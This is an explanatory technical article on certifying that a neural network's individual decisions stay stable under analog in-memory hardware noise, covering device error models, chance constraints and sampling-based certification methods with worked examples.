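# Probabilistic guarantees that neural network decisions are stable under hardware noise

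## Hardware noise and how it reaches a decision

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as an image, into one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An ordinary digital processor computes with exactly the weights it has in memory, but some newer hardware holds each weight as a physical quantity, such as the conductance of a tiny resistor, that always differs slightly from the intended value. The same network can then give different answers to the same image on two chips, or on one chip at different times. A probabilistic guarantee of stability puts a small upper bound on the probability that hardware error changes the network's answer to a particular input.

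Engineers accept the error because the hardware saves energy. A conventional chip uses much of its time and power moving weights between memory and processor. Analog in-memory computing avoids this by doing the multiplication inside the memory.

### The crossbar

The basic circuit is the crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at every crossing. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks*, explain how it multiplies. Each cell has a conductance g, the inverse of its resistance, which represents a weight. The circuit applies a voltage Vᵢ to row i. By Ohm's law, the cell in that row passes a current Vᵢgᵢ into its column. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents in the column add up:

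I = V₁g₁ + V₂g₂ + … + Vₙgₙ

Each column computes the product of the input vector with its weights. All the columns work in parallel, so a single step yields the product with the whole matrix.

*Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) models a 512 × 512 array. The array represents each weight as the difference between two conductances, because weights are often negative and a conductance cannot be. It encodes the size of an input in the length of a voltage pulse of constant height. At the edges of the array, digital-to-analog converters turn numbers into electrical signals, and analog-to-digital converters turn the column currents back into numbers. Digital circuits perform the operations between layers, such as the nonlinear activation function.

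The ideal output is Gv, where G is a matrix of conductances and v is a vector of voltages. In *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues write the real output as (G + δG)(v + δv) + δi. Most of what follows concerns δG, the error in the conductances.

### Sources of error

To store a weight, a controller sends short pulses to the cell, measures the conductance after each one, and stops once the value is within a tolerance of the target. The remaining difference from the target is the programming error, which stays fixed until the controller rewrites the cell. In *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator* (2025), Falcone, Clerico and colleagues measured this error on 32 cells of resistive memory (ReRAM), in which voltage pulses rearrange defects in an oxide, for targets from 10 to 90 microsiemens (µS). With a tolerance of 2% of the target, a cell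 needed about 11 pulses and the standard deviation of the error stayed below 1 µS. Tightening the tolerance to 0.2% brought the standard deviation below 0.1 µS but took about 89 pulses per cell. In both cases the standard deviation varied roughly linearly with the target.

Phase-change memory, which stores a value in the proportion of glassy to crystalline material, is less exact. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses a formula that Le Gallo and colleagues fitted to a 64-core phase-change chip. The stored weight is w plus a Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation

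σ_w = c₀M + c₁|w| + c₂|w|²/M + c₃|w|³/M²

where M is the largest absolute weight in the column. With the fitted coefficients, σ_w comes to 1.4% of M for a weight of zero, about 5% for a weight of M/2 and nearly 12% for a weight of M. Large weights get the largest errors.

Read noise is random variation that arises anew each time the circuit reads a stored value. The usual model of the value read is g + σ_read·z, with a new standard normal z for every read. Falcone and colleagues cite a σ_read between 0.2% and 2% of the target for ReRAM cells like theirs. Treating the draws as independent is an idealisation, because the noise has a 1/f spectrum. Slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, so two reads in quick succession share part of their error. Luquin and colleagues found that σ_read also depends on the conductance and on the length of the read. In their array, the length of the read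 encodes the input, so the size of the noise depends on the input.

Drift is the slow change in a cell's conductance after programming. The standard model for phase-change cells is a power law, g(t) = g(t₀)·(t/t₀)^(−ν). In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) designed a cell to suppress drift and measured a median ν of 0.006 over 64 devices. Even at that value, conductance falls by about 7% between one second and one day after programming.

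For the ReRAM cells, an additive Gaussian describes drift better, one whose mean falls and standard deviation grows with the logarithm of time. Falcone and colleagues measured an average conductance shift of −0.7 µS after an hour. *VeRA+* (2026) gives the formula from IBM's simulation toolkit, with a mean of 0.089·log t and a standard deviation of 0.042·log t + 0.41, both in µS with t in seconds. The positive sign of the mean is almost certainly an error, because IBM's *Inference with Analog CMO-ReRAM Statistical Model* describes a decrease, and 0.089 times the natural logarithm of 3,600 is 0.73, about the size of the measured decline.

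Part of the device variability is common to a whole chip. Yan and colleagues describe a model that amounts to

g = g₀ + Δ_chip + δ_cell

where Δ_chip is the same for every cell on the die and δ_cell differs from cell to cell, possibly with similar values in neighbouring cells. The ReRAM drift data contain something of each kind. The average shift of −0.7 µS is common to the array, while the spread around the average, about 0.6 µS after ten minutes, belongs to the individual cells. But measurements on one array cannot reveal how Δ_chip varies from chip to chip, and that is what a manufacturer of many chips would need to know.

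A converter with b bits and a largest value of β rounds in steps of β/(2^(b−1) − 1), which is 0.8% of β for 8 bits and 14% for 4 bits. Under the range rule in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026), a 4-bit output step is about half the typical (root-mean-square) size of the output. That paper also simulated an image classifier on phase-change memory one day after programming. Without any correction, the classifier was right on 44.4% of images with 8-bit output converters, 44.1% with 6-bit and 4.0% with 4-bit.

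Rounding error and the voltage lost in the wires are both deterministic, so the same inputs and conductances produce the same error and the same loss. Luquin and colleagues attribute most of their circuit's error, about 2.5% of the output, to the voltage loss. In their simulations, phase-change read noise contributed a similar amount.

Lowering the supply voltage of digital memory saves energy but causes some cells to return the wrong bit. The usual model flips each bit independently with a probability p that rises as the voltage falls. Flipping bit k of an integer weight changes the weight by 2ᵏ steps, so a single flip in a high bit can outweigh many small Gaussian errors. *Can We Trust LLMs on Memristors?* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses random bit flips to represent a different fault, analog cells that are permanently stuck, and cites a typical rate of about 0.5%. Its version is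 mild because it flips only the fraction bits of each number, not the sign or exponent.

### From a wrong weight to a different answer

Let W be the trained weights and ξ the hardware error, with one entry per weight. The error ξ includes programming error, read noise, drift and bit errors. On an input x, the deployed network computes a vector of class scores, f(x; W + ξ). Rounding acts on the signals between layers, so it is simplest to treat it as part of f. The noise-free network f(x; W) then has no weight errors, but its converters round the same way, so differences caused by rounding alone do not count as changes in the decision.

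Let c be the class that the noise-free network chooses. The margin is the score of c minus the highest score of any other class:

m(ξ) = f_c(x; W + ξ) − max_{k≠c} f_k(x; W + ξ)

The decision margin is positive at ξ = 0, except in ties. The decision changes when ξ makes the margin negative. The change probability is the probability of this event for one fixed x, taken over chips or over reads, depending on which the noise varies across.

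A network with eight weights is enough to follow this through. Take the input x = (1, 0.5) and two hidden units, each of which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise:

h₁ = 0.8·1 − 0.4·0.5 = 0.6

h₂ = 0.3·1 + 0.6·0.5 = 0.6

The second layer computes scores for two classes:

A = 0.9·h₁ + 0.2·h₂ = 0.66

B = 0.3·h₁ + 0.7·h₂ = 0.60

The network answers A, with a margin of 0.06. Suppose only the first weight, 0.8, is wrong. If the cell holds 0.75, h₁ falls to 0.55, the scores become 0.615 for A and 0.585 for B, and the margin halves. If the cell holds 0.68, h₁ falls to 0.48 and the scores become 0.552 for A and 0.564 for B, so the network answers B.

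The decision changes if the error in this weight falls below −0.1. The weight is the largest in its column, so the phase-change formula gives its error a standard deviation of 11.7% of 0.8, or about 0.094. Error in this weight alone would therefore change the decision in about one in seven programming attempts.

In a real network, noise alters every weight at once, and the errors pass through many layers. Yan and colleagues tested the effect on LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, using one fixed image and 10,000 random draws of ξ. The change in each class score closely followed a Gaussian distribution, and the pattern held in networks as deep as ResNet-110. They call the general claim very strong and say that it has only empirical support. Their caution matters because 10,000 draws can confirm the middle of a distribution but provide almost no information about a decision change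 that occurs once in a million draws.

### Language models on simulated memristors

These effects extend beyond digit classifiers. In a paper for the July 2026 Design Automation Conference, Wu and colleagues simulated current language models on memristors, the class of devices that includes ReRAM. They divided each weight matrix into 64 × 64 blocks and added to every weight a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ times the largest absolute weight in its block. They also flipped fraction bits with probability 1%.

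The main test model was Qwen3 0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 51.5% without noise. The score fell to 49.6% at σ = 0.005, 40.5% at 0.01, 27.3% at 0.015 and 11.4% at 0.02. The larger Qwen3 1.7B also lost most of its accuracy, falling from 74.0% to 19.0% at σ = 0.02. For comparison, the phase-change fit gives errors from 1.4% to 12% of the largest weight in a column. A column's largest weight is often smaller than a block's, so the two scales do not match exactly, but σ = 0.02 is not an extreme assumption.

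The small model also failed differently as noise increased. About 5% of its wrong responses contained no final answer at the lowest noise level, compared with 52% at the highest. The model produced long, repetitive text, and the energy per problem rose from 0.03 joules on ideal memristors to 2.63 joules, more than the 1.43 joules used by an ordinary graphics processor.

These figures are accuracies averaged over problems and sampled responses, not change probabilities, so they don't show whether the answer to a particular question is safe from hardware noise. A language model that samples its words can give two different answers even without such noise. The losses also varied by task. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the average score fell from 57.1% to 39.8%, though one of the two IFEval measures rose slightly at σ = 0.005.

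### Three properties of the error

How much can anyone guarantee about m(ξ)? It depends less on the brand of memory than on three properties of ξ.

Hardware noise is hard to analyze partly because it has so many independent components. A single 512 × 512 array has 262,144 weights, and Qwen3 0.6B has around 600 million. No method can search a space of that size direction by direction. Size also helps, because independent errors partly cancel. If 512 cells in a column each contribute an independent error with standard deviation s, the sum has a standard deviation of about 23s, whereas 512 identical errors of size s would add up to 512s.

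Hardware errors also differ in whether they stay fixed or are redrawn each time a computation runs. Repeating a computation and averaging the results reduces read noise but not programming error, which is the same in every repetition. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many rounds instead of writing it word by word. On a cluster of 16 flash-memory chips, these models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as word-by-word models. The weight errors persisted from round to round, and controlled tests ruled out averaging over the rounds as the explanation. Drift falls in between, because it is practically fixed during one computation but different a month later.

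The last is correlation, which can reduce or increase the effect of noise on the margin. For small errors the margin is approximately m(0) + a·ξ, where each entry of a is the rate at which the margin changes with one weight. Its variance is then aᵀΣa, where Σ is the covariance matrix of ξ, so the effect of correlation depends on a. In the eight-weight network, independent errors with standard deviation s give the margin a standard deviation of about 1.5s. An error of s common to all eight weights moves the margin by only 0.15s, because its effects on A and B nearly cancel. But if the converter on the column for class A reads 10% low, both weights in that column are in effect 10% too small, A's score drops from 0.66 to 0.594, and the answer changes to B.

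## What a guarantee about a single decision says

Take one input x and the class c that the noise-free network chooses for it. A guarantee that this decision is stable puts a ceiling on its change probability:

P( m(ξ) > 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here m(ξ) is the margin under the hardware error ξ, and the probability is taken over ξ alone. The risk level ε is the largest probability of a changed decision that the guarantee allows. A requirement of this form is called a chance constraint. A hard constraint would require a positive margin for every possible ξ, which is impossible under Gaussian noise because the error can be arbitrarily large.

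The formulation comes from research on networks with exact weights and random inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) states it as P(y ∈ S) ≥ 1 − p, where y is the network's output and S is a set of safe outputs. *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) also measures the margin by which the condition holds. It defines the probabilistic robustness level as the largest r such that, with probability 1 − ε, the output is inside the safe set and at least r from its edge. For a classifier, r is a margin that the network keeps in all but a fraction ε of cases. Neither definition depends on where the randomness enters, so both also apply to noise in the weights, but only some of the methods for proving the condition do.

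The transfer needs care when there are many classes, because Anderson and Sojoudi treat one linear inequality at a time. A decision among ten classes involves nine inequalities, one for each rival of c. If each rival separately scores below c with probability at least 1 − ε, the nine probabilities of failure can add up, so the bound for the whole decision is only 1 − 9ε. The margin avoids this because it compares c with its strongest rival.

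If a decision's margin follows a normal distribution whose mean is three standard deviations above zero, its change probability is the area of the bell curve below zero, 0.135%, or about one in 740. This decision satisfies the chance constraint at ε = 0.2% but not at ε = 0.1%, which requires a mean at least 3.09 standard deviations above zero. At ε = 1%, its robustness level is 0.67 standard deviations. The eight-weight network behaves very nearly like this if every weight has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.013, about 1.5% of the network's largest weight.

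The evidence for the bell-curve assumption is decent but incomplete. The LeNet experiment of Yan and colleagues supports it, and *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device-based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators* (2021) reports Gaussian changes in the outputs of several simulated networks but leaves the mathematical proof to future work. Even if every class score were exactly normal, the margin might not be, since it is the smallest of several differences between scores. The example fits best when only one other class has a score close to that of c.

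### When the certificate itself is wrong

Nobody can compute the change probability of a large network exactly. An engineer can instead draw errors at random from the noise model, compute the margin for each, and certify the decision if the margins meet a chosen criterion. But the draws may by chance include none of the errors that change the answer. The guarantee therefore needs a second probability, the certificate's failure probability β (distinct from the converter range β used earlier). This is the probability, over the draws, that the procedure certifies a decision whose change probability is above ε.

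Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, compares each run of such a procedure to the toss of a biased coin. In his field, control system design, engineers commonly set β as low as 10⁻¹². This is practical because the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/β.

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, give formulas that show what would be lost by merging the two probabilities into one number. Suppose an engineer draws 999 hardware errors and takes the smallest of the 999 margins as a floor. Averaged over all such experiments, a fresh error pushes the margin below the floor with probability 1/1000. But the floor depends on the draws, so this average is a poor guide to the floor obtained in any one experiment. In 37% of experiments the true probability of falling below the floor is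 more than 1/1000, and in 0.7% it is more than 5/1000.

Nor can a small β make up for a large ε. Compare two procedures, each applied to 10,000 inputs:

- With ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻⁶, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.01. Each correctly certified decision may change with a probability of up to one in a thousand.
- With ε = 10⁻⁶ and β = 10⁻³, the correctly certified decisions are far more stable, but the procedure may issue ten false certificates. For those ten inputs there is no bound at all, and the answer could change on half of all chips.

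The sum ε + β is the same in both cases. It bounds the overall probability that the procedure certifies a decision and the decision then changes, but it doesn't distinguish risk spread over all the inputs from risk concentrated on a few. The remedies also differ. More draws reduce β, but they don't make the decision more stable. The decision with the three-standard-deviation margin has a 0.135% probability of changing regardless of the number of draws, and only less noise or a larger margin will lower it.

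The probability that a certificate in hand is false can be much higher than β. Suppose all 10,000 inputs have a change probability slightly above ε, and β is 10⁻³. The procedure will issue up to about ten certificates, all of them false. In *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, Garatti and Campi prove a related limit for optimization from samples. Once a solution's complexity is known, meaning the number of data points from which one could reconstruct it, the data alone no longer support a probabilistic claim about the solution's risk. A mild prior assumption about the complexity, which cannot come from the data, is enough to restore such claims.

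### Claims that resemble it

Hardware papers usually report accuracy under noise, which can stay the same while many decisions change. The clearest counts of changed decisions come from quantization, the rounding of weights to fewer bits. Quantization errors are deterministic, unlike analog noise, but the changes are counted in the same way. *HiFA4* (2026) expresses the change in accuracy as (helps − hurts)/N, where "helps" is the number of wrong answers that become right, "hurts" is the number of right answers that become wrong, and N is the number of test questions. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect the result.

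*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) counted changed decisions for a 27-billion-parameter model called Clef. A 4-bit version changed 1,000 decisions, 3.2% of the total. Of these, 436 got worse and almost as many got better, so the net change was six questions. Rerunning the model in batches of eight was enough to change 130 decisions. Even the definition of a "noise-free answer" therefore has to specify the software and its settings.

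A rigorous bound on an error rate can also leave open whether a single decision is stable under hardware noise. In *RACE-AIMC*, Yousuf and Lueker-Boden (2026) simulated six analog accelerators of differing quality, chose the best one, and let it answer only when its top score beat the runner-up by more than a set threshold. For the accepted answers, about 71% of the total, they computed an upper bound on the share that are wrong. The bound averaged 7.83% over five runs, each with 95% confidence. This guarantee has the same two layers as ε and β, but its probability ranges over images on a fixed chip, and it bounds wrong answers rather than changed ones. It guarantees nothing about any particular image. The 95% confidence also applies to each run separately, as Yousuf and Lueker-Boden point out. If the runs were independent, the probability that at least one of the five bounds is false could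 be as high as 23%.

Stability doesn't imply correctness either, since the chance constraint refers to c, the class the network chose, and not to the true class. Correct decisions do tend to be more stable. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that quantization changes a larger share of a language model's incorrect answers than of its correct ones, because the incorrect ones have smaller margins. But a network can also make a wrong decision with a large margin, and a certificate for that decision guarantees the same mistake on nearly every chip.

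A chance constraint also permits bad devices if they are rare enough. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (2026) reports that even when programming keeps every weight error small, the worst combination of those weight errors can drive a network's error rate towards 100%, and that 100,000 random trials can fail to find that combination. A guarantee for every admissible device would have to rule it out.

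The last related property is robustness to an altered input, which most of the verification literature studies. If the first input to the eight-weight network drops from 1 to 0.8 and every weight stays exact, the scores become 0.504 for A and 0.510 for B. This changes the answer, and better memory cells would not prevent it because the weights are already exact.

### Fragile inputs

How much does stability vary between inputs on the same hardware? Quite a lot, according to Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026), in *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*. The group, at Purdue University, looked for a quantity that would tell fragile images from stable ones. It chose the curvature of the loss L(x, y), the penalty that training minimizes, which compares the network's output on x with the true label y. The formula is

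curv(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖ ∇ₓ( L(x + h·vᵢ, y) − L(x, y) ) ‖

Each vᵢ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, h is 0.001 and n is 10. The formula measures how much the gradient of the loss changes when the image is nudged slightly in ten random directions.

They then simulated ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers, on analog hardware with IBM's toolkit. The full noise setting combined 9-bit output converters, small fixed deviations in the weights, and a phase-change memory model with programming error, read noise and drift. They programmed the weights once for each configuration and did not retrain the networks or compensate for drift. They sorted the images by curvature into ten equal groups and computed each group's failure rate, where a failure was an image that the digital network classified correctly and the analog one did not.

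| Dataset | ResNet-18, lowest tenth | ResNet-18, highest tenth | ResNet-50, lowest tenth | ResNet-50, highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14% | 3.4% | 2.67% | 29.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.34% | 13.75% | 8.54% | 44.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 26.45% | 56.62% | 41.48% | 69.45% |
| ImageNet-1K | 73.69% | 94.93% | 97.76% | 99.3% |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, failures were 24 times as common in the highest tenth as in the lowest for ResNet-18, and 11 times as common for ResNet-50. On ImageNet almost every decision failed, as expected for a large network without any compensation, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to how often decisions would fail on a well-run chip. The main finding is the ordering, which held in all eight cases, probably because the loss curves most where two classes have nearly equal scores, which is also where the margin is small.

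These rates are not change probabilities, because they leave out every change that starts from a wrong answer and come from a single programming of the weights. With only one programming, a rate of 0.14% could mean that each image in the group has a change probability of 0.14%, or that one image in 700 fails on practically every chip and the others never do.

Error rates in hardware can be very uneven. In *A statistical noise model for a class of Physically Unclonable Functions* (2014), about 80% of the measured memory cells gave the wrong bit less than 2% of the time, while 2.3% did so more than 40% of the time.

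For the same reason, curvature can't certify that a decision is stable. Computing it requires the true label, which is unknown for a new input. Even with the label, low curvature doesn't give a bound on the probability that noise changes the decision for that image. The experiment shows only that low-curvature images fail less often as a group.

Computing the noise-free margin requires no label, but the margin alone isn't a certificate either. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) tested whether small margins identify the decisions that change when software converts a network to 8-bit arithmetic. They did when the conversion preserved accuracy, but when it changed a large share of decisions, confident ones changed too. A margin is informative only relative to how far the noise moves it, so the example above gives the mean margin in standard deviations.

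### Many chips or many reads

The practical meaning of ε depends on what is random, which the chance constraint does not specify. If all the hardware error is frozen programming error, a change probability of 0.135% means that about one chip in 740 gives a different answer to this input, and does so every time. If all the error is read noise, it means that every chip gives a different answer to this input about once in 740 runs.

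Researchers often settle this in their simulations without much comment. Feng and colleagues drew one set of weight errors per random seed and kept it for every question, which correctly represents one programmed chip. Their main test used three seeds per noise level, so it covered three chips at each level. If a fault affects one chip in ten, there is a 73% probability that none of the three chips will have it.

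Real hardware has both kinds of error. *Threshold-based Obfuscated Keys with Quantifiable Security against Invasive Readout* (2017) uses a simple model of memory cells by Roel Maes that combines them. Each cell has a normally distributed variable fixed at manufacture, plus a new normally distributed noise variable at each evaluation. The paper fits this model to simulations of 512 cells, each evaluated 300 times. The equivalent experiment for a neural network would program many chips and run the same input many times on each.

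Let p(chip) be the change probability over the reads of one given chip. The guarantee then takes a nested form:

P_chip( p(chip) ≤ ε_read ) ≥ 1 − ε_chip

For most chips, most reads agree with the noise-free network. Drift changes p(chip) as the chip ages, so the guarantee must also specify the time since programming.

The nested form implies that the pooled change probability, taken over chips and reads together, is at most ε_chip + ε_read. A pooled bound implies only a weaker nested one. If the pooled change probability is ε, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction ε/t of the chips can have p(chip) above t. For the three-standard-deviation margin and t = 1%, that allows up to 13.5% of chips. The figure is much lower, about 2.8%, if we know that programming error and read noise are independent and each contributes half of the margin's variance.

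Majority voting shows how much depends on the distinction. Run the same input five times and take the most common answer. Suppose each run has a change probability p of 5%, and count the vote as changed if at least three runs are. If the hardware redraws its errors independently for each run, the probability of a changed vote is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.12%

If the errors are frozen, all five runs give the same answer, so the probability stays at 5% and four of the runs waste energy.

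Mixed cases fall in between, depending on how the 5% is distributed over chips. If a quarter of the chips have a change probability of 20% and the rest have none, voting reduces the total to about 1.4%. If a tenth of the chips have a change probability of 50%, voting does not help, because the majority decision on those chips also changes half the time. *A Secure Back-up and Restore for Resource-Constrained IoT based on Nanotechnology* (2020) describes this problem in circuits that derive secret keys from memory cells, where majority voting works poorly for bits that flip nearly half the time, even with many samples. Correlation between successive reads weakens voting further.

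If errors are frozen, the votes must come from different devices. In *Committee machines*, Joksas, Freitas and colleagues (2019) averaged the outputs of several memristor networks and raised accuracy despite faulty devices and device variability. *Layer Ensemble Averaging for Improving Memristor-Based Artificial Neural Network Performance* (2024) averages within each layer instead, writing the same weights to several sets of cells and averaging their outputs. The copies must be of similar quality. When Yousuf and Lueker-Boden averaged all six of their accelerators, which varied in quality, accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 81.0% for the best one alone.

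## Certifying a decision by sampling devices

The most direct way to certify a decision is to test it on many devices. The tester fixes the input x, draws n hardware errors independently, runs the noisy network once with each, and counts how often the answer differs from c. A draw can be a physical chip with newly programmed weights or a simulated chip whose errors come from a noise model. With simulated chips, the certificate is only as reliable as that noise model.

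### Counting changed decisions

Suppose the true change probability p is above ε. Each device leaves the decision unchanged with probability 1 − p, so all n devices do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. If an engineer certifies the decision only when no device changes it, the probability of a false certificate is therefore at most β as soon as

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ β

Solving for n gives ln β / ln(1 − ε), rounded up. For β = 5%, n is roughly 3/ε, and ε = 1% requires 299 devices.

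The derivation does not depend on the network's size, its activation functions or the shape of the noise distribution. A network with eight weights and one with 600 million both need 299 devices. The sampled devices must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the deployed devices. The method becomes impractical for very small risks, since ε = 10⁻⁹ would take three billion devices.

For ε = 5% the formula gives 59. Nuclear engineers know this number from the Wilks 95/95 rule. If they run an accident simulation 59 times with randomly drawn conditions, they can be 95% confident that the highest temperature is at least as high as 95% of the temperatures the simulation could produce.

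A rule that tolerates no changes can reject good decisions. The earlier example, with a mean margin three standard deviations above zero, has a change probability of 0.135%, well below 1%. Yet the probability that none of 299 devices changes the decision is only 67%, so the engineer would reject it about one time in three.

Tolerating a few changes helps, at the price of more devices. If k of n devices change the decision, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the change probability is the value q that solves

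Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = β

The left side is the probability of k or fewer changes when the change probability is q. For example, two changes among 1,000 devices give an upper limit of 0.63% at β = 5%. The textbook Clopper–Pearson interval also has a lower limit and splits β between the two limits, but a certificate needs only the upper limit. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the rule above.

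Devices needed for β = 5%:

| Risk level ε | No changes | At most one change | At most two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The decision with the three-standard-deviation margin passes the 473-device test 87% of the time and the 628-device test 95% of the time.

The engineer has to choose n and k before looking at the results. Suppose one of the first 299 devices changes the decision, and the engineer tests 174 more in the hope of passing the 473-device test instead. For a decision with a change probability of 1%, allowing this second attempt raises the total chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

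Counting can also certify the nested guarantee, which separates chips from reads. Each chip runs the input 299 times and passes if no run changes the decision. A bad chip is one that changes the decision with probability above 1% per read. If reads are independent, a bad chip passes with probability at most 5%. If more than 5% of chips are bad, a randomly chosen chip passes with probability at most 1 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 95.25%, and 62 such chips all pass with probability below 5%. So if all 62 chips pass, the 18,538 runs certify with 95% confidence that at least 95% of chips change the decision on no more than 1% of reads.

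### The whole margin distribution

Counting uses only the sign of each margin. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality uses all the values. Let F(t) be the probability that the margin is at most t, and F̂(t) the fraction of sampled margins that are at most t. Then

P( maxₜ |F̂(t) − F(t)| > η ) ≤ 2e^(−2nη²)

With η = 0.01 and β = 5%, this requires 18,445 samples. The engineer can then estimate the probability that the margin falls below zero, 0.1 or any other value to within 0.01, with at most a 5% chance that any of these estimates is off by more. If only the sign of the margin matters, the binomial rule uses the samples more efficiently. When none of the 18,445 devices changes the decision, it bounds the probability of a change by 0.016%, compared with 1% from the DKW inequality.

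*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a software toolbox that offers the DKW inequality and a sampling rule from optimization theory. Its tests use random inputs, not random weights. One test added Gaussian noise with variance 0.25 to every pixel of a handwritten 7 and checked whether a classifier would still output 7 with probability 99%. At β = 0.1%, the DKW method needed 38,005 samples and the optimization rule 1,251, and neither could certify the decision. The toolbox calculated the 1,251 with a simplified formula that overestimates n, and the exact binomial rule would have needed only 688 samples.

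When a requirement fails, or holds too easily, the toolbox computes how far to enlarge or shrink the set of acceptable outputs. In one example, the inputs followed a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean. The goal was to find a circle containing the output with probability 99.9%. The DKW method used 3,800,452 samples and gave a radius of about 767, while the optimization rule used 12,510 samples and gave a radius of 16,221.

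That comparison makes the DKW method look better than it is. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues took the radius at which the sampled distribution reaches 99.9%, but with η = 0.1% the sampled distribution may be too high by that amount, so the inequality guarantees only 99.8%. In their test of a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft, the target was 90% and η was 10%, so the inequality guarantees only 80%.

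### From a chance constraint to hard constraints

The optimization rule in SAVER comes from the scenario approach, a method for choosing a design under uncertainty. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) starts from the older methods of robust optimization, which uses hard constraints, and chance-constrained optimization. The scenario approach aims to satisfy the chance constraint but enforces the design's requirements only on randomly sampled values, called scenarios.

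Anderson and Sojoudi (2021), in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, apply this to neural networks. Let y be the network's random vector of scores. They look for a region of score space that contains y with high probability and lies as far as possible inside the safe set. A vector of parameters θ describes the region h(θ), for instance the centre and radius of a ball. The program is

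maximize r(θ) − λ·v(θ) subject to P( y ∈ h(θ) ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here r(θ) is the smallest margin anywhere in the region, v(θ) grows with the region's size, and λ sets how much the engineer values a small region. If r(θ) is positive at the solution, the decision is stable at risk level ε.

Nobody can evaluate the chance constraint exactly for a large network, and it is generally not convex even when every candidate region is. (In a convex problem any local optimum is a global one, so standard solvers can find it.) Anderson and Sojoudi therefore draw n noisy inputs, compute the outputs y₁, …, yₙ, and replace the chance constraint with n hard ones:

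yⱼ ∈ h(θ) for j = 1, …, n

The solution contains every sampled output, but it could still miss more than a fraction ε of future ones. This risk grows with the number d of free parameters, because a flexible region can fit the sample too closely. For a convex program, the probability of missing more than ε is at most the probability of fewer than d successes in n trials that each succeed with probability ε. Campi and Garatti (2007) showed in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Robust Convex Programs* that their bound cannot be improved in general, because it is exact for problems they call fully supported.

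This is the Clopper–Pearson sum with d − 1 in place of k, so the columns of the table above also give the sample sizes for one, two and three free parameters. A ball in the space of ten class scores has eleven parameters, ten for its centre and one for its radius, and needs about 1,690 samples at ε = 1% and β = 5%. Anderson and Sojoudi use a simpler sufficient condition, n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), which gives 2,800.

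The convexity condition allows nonlinear neural networks. According to *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013), the constraint has to be convex only in the design parameters, for each fixed value of the uncertain quantity, and the sampled problem must have a unique solution. The output can depend on the noise in any way.

### What the experiment found

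Anderson and Sojoudi compared their method with PROVEN, an earlier method that computes linear bounds on the margin instead of sampling. They used classifiers of handwritten digits and added uniform noise to every pixel, up to a given radius. For each of ten images they chose one rival class at random and computed a lower bound on the margin that the network keeps with probability 1 − ε. Their failure probability was 10⁻⁵, which under their condition takes 25,026 samples at ε = 0.1%. These are the average lower bounds at that ε for a digit network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units:

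| Noise radius | PROVEN | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68.87 | 36.86 |
| 0.024 | 44.14 | 35.97 |
| 0.05 | −111.09 | 34.32 |
| 0.1 | −729.24 | 31.10 |
| 0.5 | −6,872.3 | 6.89 |

A worst-case method could rule out every change of answer only up to a radius of 0.024. PROVEN's bound turns negative slightly above that radius, while the sampled bound is still positive at twenty times 0.024. Each sampled bound took about two seconds to compute on a laptop. For two smaller networks, an exact calculation found that the smallest perturbation able to change the answer had an average radius of about 0.07, yet sampling certified them up to an average radius of 0.1. This is possible because random noise almost never produces one of the perturbations that change the answer, even though they typically exist at that size.

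At radius 0.5 the average bound is positive, but another table in Anderson and Sojoudi's technical report shows that only 80% of the images were certified. Each certificate also covers only one randomly chosen rival class, so it does not rule out the noise pushing the image into one of the other eight.

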